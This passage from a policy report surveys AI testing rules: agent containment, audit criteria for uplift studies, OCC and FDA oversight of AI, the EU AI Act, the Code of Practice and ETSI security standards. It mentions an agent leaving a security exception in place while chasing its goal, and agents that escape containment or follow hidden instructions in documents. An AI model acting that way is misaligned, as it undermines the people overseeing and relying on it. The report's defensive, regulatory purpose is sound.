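- Have people and AI systems attack the barriers before relying on them, but use AI for this only if an agent that strays can't damage critical systems.
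- Prepare a quick way to stop the agent, and practise using it.
- Give outsiders a way to report an incident, and plan how to notify affected parties and the government.

A channel for reports from outsiders might have shortened the five days in the Hugging Face case, if Hugging Face had known whom to contact. The agencies also want organisations to set criteria for *near-misses*, events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. For example, if an agent finds an open internet connection and a monitor stops it, nobody is harmed, but other laboratories would benefit from hearing about it.

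Containment can make a test less realistic. An agent on a sealed practice network can't look up a newly published flaw the way a real attacker would, so it may score lower than it would with internet access. Evaluators can reduce this gap, but not eliminate it, by copying useful web pages into the network. A report should therefore state which resources the agent lacked.

Rules for running tests safely are easier to standardise than the tests themselves. The rule "Stop the agent if it contacts an address outside the approved list" works for any agent, whatever skill the evaluator is measuring. It has little relevance to the yeast study, where the equivalent rules would concern laboratory safety and what participants learn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident readiness among model developers, and the division of duties between developers, deployers and users,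 as areas for further work.

### What an auditor could check

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Outside auditors will therefore soon need criteria they can apply. The European Union also imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, but most American documents on testing are voluntary.

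An auditor today could start with the developer's own frontier AI framework. If it promises an uplift study before each major release, the auditor can check whether those studies took place. The auditor could also compare the company's work with NIST's draft practices for benchmarks, the reporting advice in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and the October key practices, which recommend working with independent auditors. None of these sets a level of biological or chemical uplift at which a developer must hold a model back. The government has a threshold for hacking, but auditors can't use it without access to classified material.

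Suppose two developers each get the yeast study's result of 18 successes against 10. One writes that it found no statistically significant uplift and releases its model. The other notices that the uplift could be as high as 33 points and delays release until it has added safeguards. Each may have followed its own framework exactly, so an auditor who checks only for conformity would have to pass both.

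The usual rule of significance also rewards weak studies. A developer that tests 20 people will nearly always fail to find a significant difference, and can then report that it found none. A criterion based on the upper end of the interval would encourage larger studies instead. For example, a standard might allow release without extra safeguards only if the study shows that uplift is probably below 10 points. Even if 20% of people succeeded in both groups, a developer would need about 123 people in each group to meet that standard. With 50 in each, the upper end would be about 16 points, and the developer would have to recruit more people or add the safeguards.

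Statisticians can work out how many people a study needs to test a 10-point limit, but the right limit depends on how much harm one additional success could cause and how well the proxy represents the real task. The figure for biology would therefore not carry over to chemistry. Auditors would also need a fixed baseline, because a model could stay within the limit when compared with last year's model but exceed it when compared with the internet alone. Comments on NIST's uplift draft close in February 2027, leaving about ten months to settle such questions before Illinois's audit requirement begins.

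## Testing rules for banks and medical devices

Regulators can set a limit on errors more easily when they know what people will use a system for. A bank can work out what it loses when a borrower defaults, and doctors know what can happen to a patient whose pneumonia goes unnoticed. Supervisors were also checking the methods of banks and medical device makers long before chat models appeared. US supervisors in both fields have since issued advice on AI, but their powers differ. A manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software that reads X-rays, whereas a bank can start using a new credit model and discuss it with its examiners afterwards.

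### The framework for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its bank examiners evaluate how banks use AI in their ordinary business. The OCC's announcement, *Super Intelligence* (2026), concerns supervision rather than the design of AI. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to assess themselves against the framework, and it contains no enforceable standards. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, had a person review it, and intends to update it regularly.

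Banks will probably study it anyway. Tolomia (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already discussed AI in every routine examination but had not required specific practices. Guidance may also legally count as a rule. An opinion piece in American Banker recalls that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached that conclusion about the regulators' 2011 guidance on models.

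The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The questions in the table are examples for an agent that makes payments on behalf of a bank's customers.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can the agent add new payees, or only pay existing ones? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | Can the bank recover a mistaken payment? |
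| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Does a person approve payments above $1,000? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Who receives an alert at three in the morning? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can staff make urgent payments while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last try to get round the $1,000 limit? |

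The framework also illustrates how banks could sort uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much of the decision the bank hands over to the AI, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and what the system has permission to do.

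This division is more useful to a red team than the one ISO and IEC's joint group once planned, which separated systems by how they learn, because an examiner who knows that an agent can move money can tell where to look first. But the tiers are only illustrative, so two banks could put the same agent in different tiers and test it with different degrees of care.

### A credit model, a fraud detector and an agent

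Regulators needed two documents even for one industry. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised their guidance on the risks of using models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies left out generative AI and agents because these are new and changing quickly. The November framework is mainly for those systems.

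The April guidance therefore covers a conventional credit model. According to Domino, which sells model-building software, it also covers a fraud detector that scores each card payment. If a bank connects the fraud detector to an agent that freezes accounts, the bank needs both documents, because an ordinary model produces the score but the agent acts on it.

Neither document contains a compulsory test. Morrison Foerster notes that, for systems covered by the November framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. A bank should therefore test a payment agent harder than a program that suggests subject lines for emails. The April guidance covers two main ways of checking a model. Reviewers examine its *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, and use *outcomes analysis* to compare its predictions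 with what happened.

Outcomes analysis works well for the credit model. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers will default within a year, which is 200 people. If defaults were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{5{,}000\times 0.04\times 0.96}\approx 13.9,$$

so the bank should usually see between about 173 and 227 defaults. If 260 people default, the model was probably too optimistic. The bank can't be certain, because borrowers lose their jobs together in a recession, and the model may have been sound for the economy it was built for. The test also tells the bank nothing about the people it rejected, since it never finds out whether they would have repaid. Still, a validator can write down the prediction, the date and the acceptable range before the year begins, which nobody can do for a chat model's answers in general.

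The fraud detector needs the same comparison, and it also needs red-teaming. Thieves learn which card payments get through and change their methods, whereas borrowers don't usually study a credit model for weak points. Last year's results may therefore overstate how much fraud the detector will catch this year. A red team could try to pass stolen-card payments through a copy of the system, for instance by splitting a large purchase into small ones or imitating the customer's usual shopping. The aim is to find fraud that the detector has not seen, since ordinary validation measures how well it recognises known fraud.

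For the agent, past results are an even weaker guide. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank might require a person to approve every action, or let the agent act while someone watches and can step in. The choice depends partly on volume. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a day and each check takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours of staff time. The bank could hire two or three people to check them all, or check only payments above a limit and have a red team try to get harmful payments through below it.

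Red teaming fits most clearly into the cybersecurity component of the November framework, where a bank may count an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface. A red team could work through those permissions one by one. But Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, points out that an agent can create weaknesses by taking an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal, and that these can build up as it keeps working. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of payments might leave a temporary exception to a security check in place. The bank should look for such weaknesses in tests that involve no attacker.

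The April definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a script that automatically pays every invoice under $500. If nobody regards the script as an agent, it may not come under the AI framework either. It still isn't exempt from supervision, because the bank has a general duty to control its operational risks. The OCC's emphasis on consequences is sensible here, since a thief could steal money by sending invoices for $499 regardless of how the software that pays them works.

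### How the FDA reviews an AI device

The FDA organises its review around *intended use*, the medical purpose for which the manufacturer offers a product. For software that reads chest X-rays, the manufacturer has to explain which patients it is for, who will use the result, and whether it makes a diagnosis or only moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's list. Each answer affects what evidence the FDA needs.

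Medical devices have three main routes to market. The *510(k)* route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *De Novo* review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and *premarket approval* is for devices with the highest risk. A pneumonia classifier that resembles an existing product could therefore need less new evidence than one with a new purpose, even if both use the same type of model.

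In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices across their whole life, from design to use in hospitals. The 67-page draft covers matters such as risks, data and the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and the FDA had put the final version on the B-list of its plans, which is for lower-priority documents.

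Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA increasingly wants developers to test safety and performance in representative populations, address bias early, and monitor for drift after release, so a high score alone is not enough. A manufacturer that had tested its classifier only at the hospital that supplied its training data could still conform to NIST's outline, but an FDA reviewer could ask for results from other hospitals and withhold permission until they arrived. The documents might be identical in both cases, but at the FDA someone with authority reads them with a particular use in mind.

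### Changes after approval

The manufacturer of an AI device may want to retrain its model after the FDA has assessed it, but changes to a device with premarket approval generally require a further application. The FDA can assess some future changes in advance under a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, provided they follow the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

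The FDA finalised its advice on these plans in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The recommendations are not binding, but they cover all three routes to the market, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. They also cover changes that still need a new application. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its classifier each year on images from new scanners. Offering it for children as well as adults, or for tuberculosis as well as pneumonia, would still need a new application, because the original evidence may not apply.

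A plan needs a performance criterion, and even a simple one takes some care. Suppose the manufacturer may release a retrained version only if it finds at least 95 of 100 new pneumonia cases. If the new version's true sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) is exactly 95%, it will fail about 38% of the time through bad luck. If its true sensitivity is only 92%, it will still pass about 18% of the time. A manufacturer that trained five such versions and tested each on a separate set of 100 cases would have about a 63% chance that at least one passed:

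$$1-(1-0.18)^5\approx 0.63.$$

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and use a larger sample, or require the manufacturer to report every version it tried. Repeated attacks on an agent raise the same difficulty, except that here the manufacturer benefits from the repetition.

### Generative devices

Intended use also determines whether generative AI is a medical device. A company that sells a chat model to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays is selling a device, but the same model offered for general conversation doesn't become one just because people ask it about their coughs. In November 2024 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, for advice on devices that contain generative AI.

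Medical devices that use generative models are harder to evaluate with the usual evidence. Suppose a product writes a complete draft report on each X-ray instead of answering "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It may identify pneumonia correctly but invent a broken rib. A sensitivity figure for pneumonia would not reflect that error. The manufacturer could restrict the report to ten named findings and measure each one, or ask radiologists to grade whole reports. Restricting the report makes the product easier to test but removes some of the reason for using a generative model.

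A change control plan is also harder to follow if the manufacturer builds on a model that another company updates. The manufacturer can test each update before using it only if the supplier announces updates and keeps the old version available during testing. A contract that guarantees both may be as important for safety as any accuracy test.

Ordinary validation provides most of the evidence for the X-ray classifier, and red teaming applies mainly to its security. The Congressional Research Service notes that cybersecurity will be relevant for many AI devices, and the FDA recommends penetration testing in its security guidance for manufacturers. A red team could try to alter images on their way from the scanner or tamper with the training data. A red team has more to test in a generative device, because a patient or doctor might prompt it to give advice outside its intended use, and a manufacturer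 that tested it only with suitable questions would not discover this.

### One classifier in two settings

The X-ray classifier is the Frontier Model Forum's example of a system that is fairly easy to test, but a single pair of figures still isn't enough to judge whether it is good enough. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 95% and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia. An emergency department uses it on patients with a cough and fever, of whom 100 in 1,000 have pneumonia. Another hospital uses it on routine X-rays before operations, where only 10 in 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

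| Among 1,000 patients | Emergency department | Routine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms, on average | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alarms, on average | 90 | 99 |
| Missed cases, on average | 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 51% | 9% |

The software is identical, and so are its sensitivity and specificity. But false alarms come from healthy people, and there are more of them among the routine patients, while there are far fewer real cases to find. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $\pi$ the share of patients who are ill, the share of alarms that are right is

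$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

The manufacturer would have to raise the specificity from 90% to about 99% for half the alarms in the routine setting to be correct, with sensitivity unchanged. A regulator that required 99% everywhere might keep a useful product out of emergency departments, but accepting 90% everywhere might mean approving a product that overwhelms a hospital with false alarms.

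The manufacturer could instead change the score at which the software raises an alarm. If a stricter cutoff gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, about 45% of the alarms in the routine setting would be right, but the software would miss two of the ten cases. In the emergency department, the same cutoff would miss 20 of the 100 cases, which could be much worse than 90 unnecessary second looks. The same model may therefore need a different cutoff and a different criterion for each setting.

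The software may still be useful at 9%. If an alarm only makes a radiologist look at the image a few minutes sooner, 99 false alarms may do little harm. If patients get antibiotics or have their operations postponed, the same number could be unacceptable. Radiologists may also start to ignore the software once they notice that nine alarms in ten are wrong. The 95% may not hold in the routine setting either, because pneumonia in people without symptoms could be milder and harder to see. The regulator therefore has to know what happens after an alarm as well as which patients are scanned.

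### Arguments for and against sector rules

All this supports writing rules for particular uses. The people who write them know the harms and can find out how common each one is. They can also specify the purpose a result must be good enough for, which gives a figure such as 99% specificity a practical meaning. The OCC's documents show that regulators may still decline to set a pass mark, but a bank can set one for its credit model and defend it to an examiner.

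Banks also already have supervisors. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have some tools for checking that banks' AI operates safely. They can visit a bank, ask for its records and return the next year. A new AI regulator would have to build that access and knowledge of banking. But it might know more about AI agents, and an examiner who has spent 20 years on credit models won't necessarily recognise a weak red team.

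Separate regulators create duplicate work for companies. Seven weeks before the OCC issued its framework, the umbrella group of state bank regulators published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. A company that sells the same fraud detector to national and state banks may have to describe the same tests in two ways. If it also sells software to hospitals, the FDA may ask for a third description. Common terms and a common format for test records would remove some of this work without forcing the regulators to accept the same results.

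Critics worry more about gaps in the rules. After the April guidance, the writer in American Banker agreed that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objected that regulators had removed them without a replacement. For more than six months, banks had no equivalent document for generative AI and agents. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face the risks, even though regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance. NIST keeps methods out of its general standard for the same reason, so a rule for one industry faces the same problem as a general one.

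There are also gaps between different industries' rules. For example, a chat model not sold as a medical device can give a parent dangerous advice about a child's fever. The FDA's rules for devices may not apply, although the advice could do as much harm as a faulty classifier. Intended use is a good basis for choosing a test, but people don't always use a general-purpose model as its developer intended.

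The same model may also summarise notes in a hospital, answer customers in a bank and run a shop's AI agent. If hidden instructions in a document can take control of the model, all three products may share the weakness. Each buyer could pay a red team to find it separately, but only the developer could retrain the model. The developer is neither a bank nor a device manufacturer, so bank and device regulators may have little direct power over it. Having the developer test the model once would be cheaper and could protect every buyer, but the bank would still have to check its payment limits and the hospital would have to check its patients' notes. European lawmakers faced the same difficulty when they listed high-risk uses, and added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

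## The European Union's AI Act: one law for many kinds of system

The European Union has one general law on AI, the AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The original 2021 proposal sorted AI only by risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

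### High-risk systems and powerful models

An AI system can be *high-risk* in two ways. It can be a product that existing EU safety law covers, such as a medical device, or the safety component of such a product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers fields such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must also resist attempts to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

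Article 15 contains no figures. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The manufacturer of the X-ray classifier can therefore set a target of catching 91% of pneumonia cases if it can justify that figure, but it can't choose the target after seeing the test results.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

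The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Frontier Model Forum gave no such definition when it asked NIST for guidance on "advanced" models. The threshold is easy to check but will become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing a given ability requires, a model equal to one that took $1.6\times10^{25}$ operations will need only $0.8\times10^{25}$ and fall below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can still designate such a model individually.

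| Product | Classification | Main testing duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier | High-risk, as a medical device | Article 15, and tests against thresholds set in advance | 2 August 2028 |
| Program that ranks job applicants | High-risk, because Annex III includes hiring | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| Frontier chat model | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
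| Personal agent with mailbox and payments | Probably not high-risk | None for the whole agent, though Article 55 may cover the model inside it | Not applicable |

The dates for the first two rows come from the 2026 amendments, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Without the amendments, both products would have come under the high-risk rules sooner. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that some systems already on the market also get a grace period. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

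The last row shows a weakness of sorting by use. An agent that pays its owner's bills can lose a lot of money to a forged invoice, but Annex III does not list personal payments. Other laws on payments and product security may apply to the agent, but the AI Act requires less testing from its builder than from the builder of a program that filters applications for a summer job.

The amendments also address overlaps between the Act and the rules for particular products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for a product if the safety law for that product gives equal or better protection. The maker of a medical device might then have to prove a given property only once.

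### Standards that can settle a legal question

A requirement for "appropriate accuracy" is too vague to test. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have usually put only essential requirements for products into law and left the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which the Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write. For the AI Act, the Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21.

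When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the law treats it as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Companies can prove compliance in another way, but few will want to argue with a regulator about what "appropriate" means when they could point to a published standard.

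The Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. Unlike a late NIST draft, which only delays advice, the late European standards delayed the law. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

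The first standard, EN 18286, helps providers meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system, and isn't specific to any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it on 14 October, about three years and five months after the first request. The consumer association ANEC, which helped write the standard, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

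EN 18286 is therefore mainly a process standard. A provider can use the standard to show that it has a proper procedure for testing, but not that its product is accurate enough for Article 15. In October 2026 the other requested standards were still in development, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Why the drafts are late, and what a test has to look like

The delay is partly due to the quality of the drafts. According to the European Commission, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and explain the law, but they don't write the standards or vote on them.

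CEN and CENELEC also couldn't simply adopt an international standard for quality management. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation, but rejected it for Article 17 because it has a different understanding of risk and a different objective. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas in the Act it means the likelihood and severity of harm. A hiring program that unfairly rejects older applicants may pose little risk to the company if none of them finds out, but the applicants still lose the jobs. Following TS 42119-7, ISO and IEC's red-teaming specification, won't automatically satisfy European law either.

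When the Commission reviews the finished standards, it will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. According to the checklist, a standard should:

- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contain reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements
- set requirements for the product's design and properties, not for the competence or resources of the company

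These criteria work well for the X-ray classifier. A standard could specify how to choose the images, how many to use and how to calculate the uncertainty, and two laboratories should then get similar results. The criteria are awkward for red teaming, because a search for new attacks probably wouldn't count as reproducible, although a replay of known ones would.

The third criterion makes this worse. The writer of a red-teaming standard might want to require a fraud investigator on the team, or at least 20 days of work, but the criterion arguably rules out both as requirements about competence and resources. The Commission must allow some exceptions, since a quality management standard such as EN 18286 is necessarily about an organisation. Without a similar exception for red teams, a harmonised standard might require only the replay, which would miss whatever is new.

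The criteria do not require numerical pass marks, and no single mark would suit every high-risk system. CEN and CENELEC could still specify how a provider sets and justifies its own pass mark. But if they leave the choice completely open, they will struggle to satisfy the criterion on arbitrary choices.

The Commission doesn't currently plan to write *common specifications*, its own substitute for harmonised standards, but it may reconsider if the finished standards are inadequate. It has also considered issuing guidance to fill the gap.

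### The Code of Practice for frontier models

Article 55 requires standardised protocols, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use the Code to show how they comply, but European Parliament Research stresses that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

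The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose.

Developers must evaluate the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code gives examples such as benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and simulations, and lets developers choose those that suit the risk. It also requires some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that nobody predicted. This requirement would probably fail the Commission's reproducibility test for harmonised standards, but it covers the part of red teaming that a fixed list of tests misses.

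Evaluators must make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. If a realistic attacker would connect it to hacking tools and let it try many times, a test that asks only one plain question would underestimate the danger. Evaluators therefore need suitable skills, enough time and computing power, and the access to the model that the test requires. Depending on the risk, that access can include a version with few safeguards, or a view of the model's reasoning and internal calculations.

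Signatories also need qualified independent evaluators from outside the company, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them for a risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few specialists in areas such as biological uplift. But the developer runs the search, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to check that the developer really tried.

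Each signatory to the Code sets its own acceptable level of risk. It must define measurable *risk tiers* based mainly on what the model can do, explain which tiers are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria.

Two developers with the same result from an uplift study could therefore make opposite decisions about release and both be following the Code, although the looser limit should be harder to justify. The Code improves on the frontier AI frameworks that companies write for themselves, because signatories have to send their criteria and results to the AI Office, and the Commission can enforce the Act. But the public will see at most a summary of many of these documents.

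Someone inside the company also has to be able to object. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's requirement that signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If the manager who owns the release date also judges the red team's report, the company has a conflict of interest that better testing won't fix. The Code also requires signatories to give the people with these responsibilities money, staff, information and computing power.

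### ETSI's security standard

ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, has already finished a standard on AI security. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also called EN 304 223, covers AI from design to disposal and includes systems based on deep neural networks, such as generative AI. It isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

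ETSI divides duties mainly between *developers*, who create or adapt a model or system, and *system operators*, who install and maintain it. One organisation can be both. Several of its provisions concern testing, but only those with "shall" are requirements:

| Provision | Who | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Test every released model, application and system as part of a security assessment | Developer | Shall |
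| Test the system before deployment, with the developer's support | System operator | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use | Both | Shall |
| Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills | Both | Should |
| Share the findings of tests with system operators | Developer | Should |
| Check that outputs don't let users reconstruct private parts of the model or training data | Developer | Should |
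| Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests | Developer | Should |

The developer must also analyse threats, and ETSI recommends that the analysis cover attacks such as data poisoning and model inversion. If the developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. This rule suits AI well because ETSI expects some risk to remain after the safeguards are in place.

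The ETSI provisions make sense for both the X-ray classifier and the agent. A hospital would test the classifier on its own network, and the agent's builder would check that the agent has only the permissions it needs. But the provisions don't mention red teaming by name, describe an attack for testers to try, or set a maximum attack success rate. A separate ETSI document explains how to assess conformity and may help an assessor reject a weak test.

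### One chat model in a hiring product

Suppose a software company uses another developer's frontier chat model to build a program that ranks job applications, and sells the program to employers. The model's developer must meet Article 55 because the model has systemic risk. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet Article 15. Each employer is a *deployer*, which must follow the program's instructions, monitor how it works and assign a competent person to oversee it.

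Under Article 53, a model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations, but must give its detailed evaluation results only to the authorities. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs. A large developer may offer every customer the same contract, though, so a small company may not be able to get much more.

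Some results are useful to pass along, but others have little value outside the test that produced them.

| Test | Who has to do it | What others can use |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or hacking | Model's developer | The software company needn't repeat it, but it reveals nothing about ranking applicants |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in a CV | Both | The developer's successful attacks make a good starting list, but its success rate may not apply to the product |
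| Accuracy of the rankings | Software company | Employers can use the declared accuracy if their jobs resemble the ones in the test |
| Unequal treatment of applicants | Software company | The developer's results may suggest which groups and languages to check |
| Behaviour after the model changes | Both | Early access to the new version lets the software company test it before customers use it |

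The fourth test illustrates why the software company can't leave everything to the developer. Suppose it submits 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one name suggests a man and the other a woman. In 60 pairs the program shortlists only one of the two, and in 45 of these it picks the man. If it had no preference, it would pick the man in about 30 of the 60 on average, with a standard deviation of

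$$\sqrt{60\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 3.9.$$

A result of 45 is almost four standard deviations too high, so chance is a poor explanation. The cause could be the model, the company's prompt or the way the program turns a written assessment into a score. The developer never saw the prompt or the scoring, so it could not have run this test. But if the model is the cause, other hiring products based on it may have the same problem, and the company should report the result to the developer. The Act does not specify how many unequal pairs are too many.

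Responsibility for testing can also pass from a system's supplier to its user. If an employer sets up an ordinary chat assistant to screen job applicants, it changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the employer then becomes the provider and takes on the testing duties. This partly addresses the problem of people using general-purpose products in ways their developers never intended. But a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to hand over its documentation, so the employer might have to test a system it knows very little about.

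The developer's testing duties already apply, but the software company's don't start until December 2027. Until then, Article 15 doesn't protect applicants the program rejects.

### Criticism from companies and campaigners

Many companies think the Act requires too much too soon. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause, and Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice because it thought the Code created legal uncertainty. The later amendments gave companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's critique, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that those requirements remain excessive.

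The EU's lawmakers accept part of this criticism, acknowledging in the amending law that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The extra time will help only if the standards arrive well before December 2027. Otherwise, a small provider will again have to choose its own tests and thresholds and hope that a regulator accepts them.

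Civil society groups worry more about weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 these groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act. It also reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents. It argues that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

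In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the results. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

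As evidence of balance, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and an expert whose employer pays for full-time committee work may have much more influence than a volunteer who attends once a month. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's membership list doesn't show their employers.

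Smaller interest groups have some power in the committee. An association of small businesses leads the working group that prepared the quality management standard, and the EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it hard for such groups to contribute.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, she called for more openness about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the names of the experts' employers and clients would let outsiders check the Commission's claim about balance without revealing any draft text.

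## What the standards share and where they part

None of the eight attempts to write testing criteria includes a published result that every system must reach. Authorities have set figures in two of them: the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ training operations and the classified score in the American hacking tests. But these figures only determine which models get extra scrutiny, not whether a model has failed or is safe.

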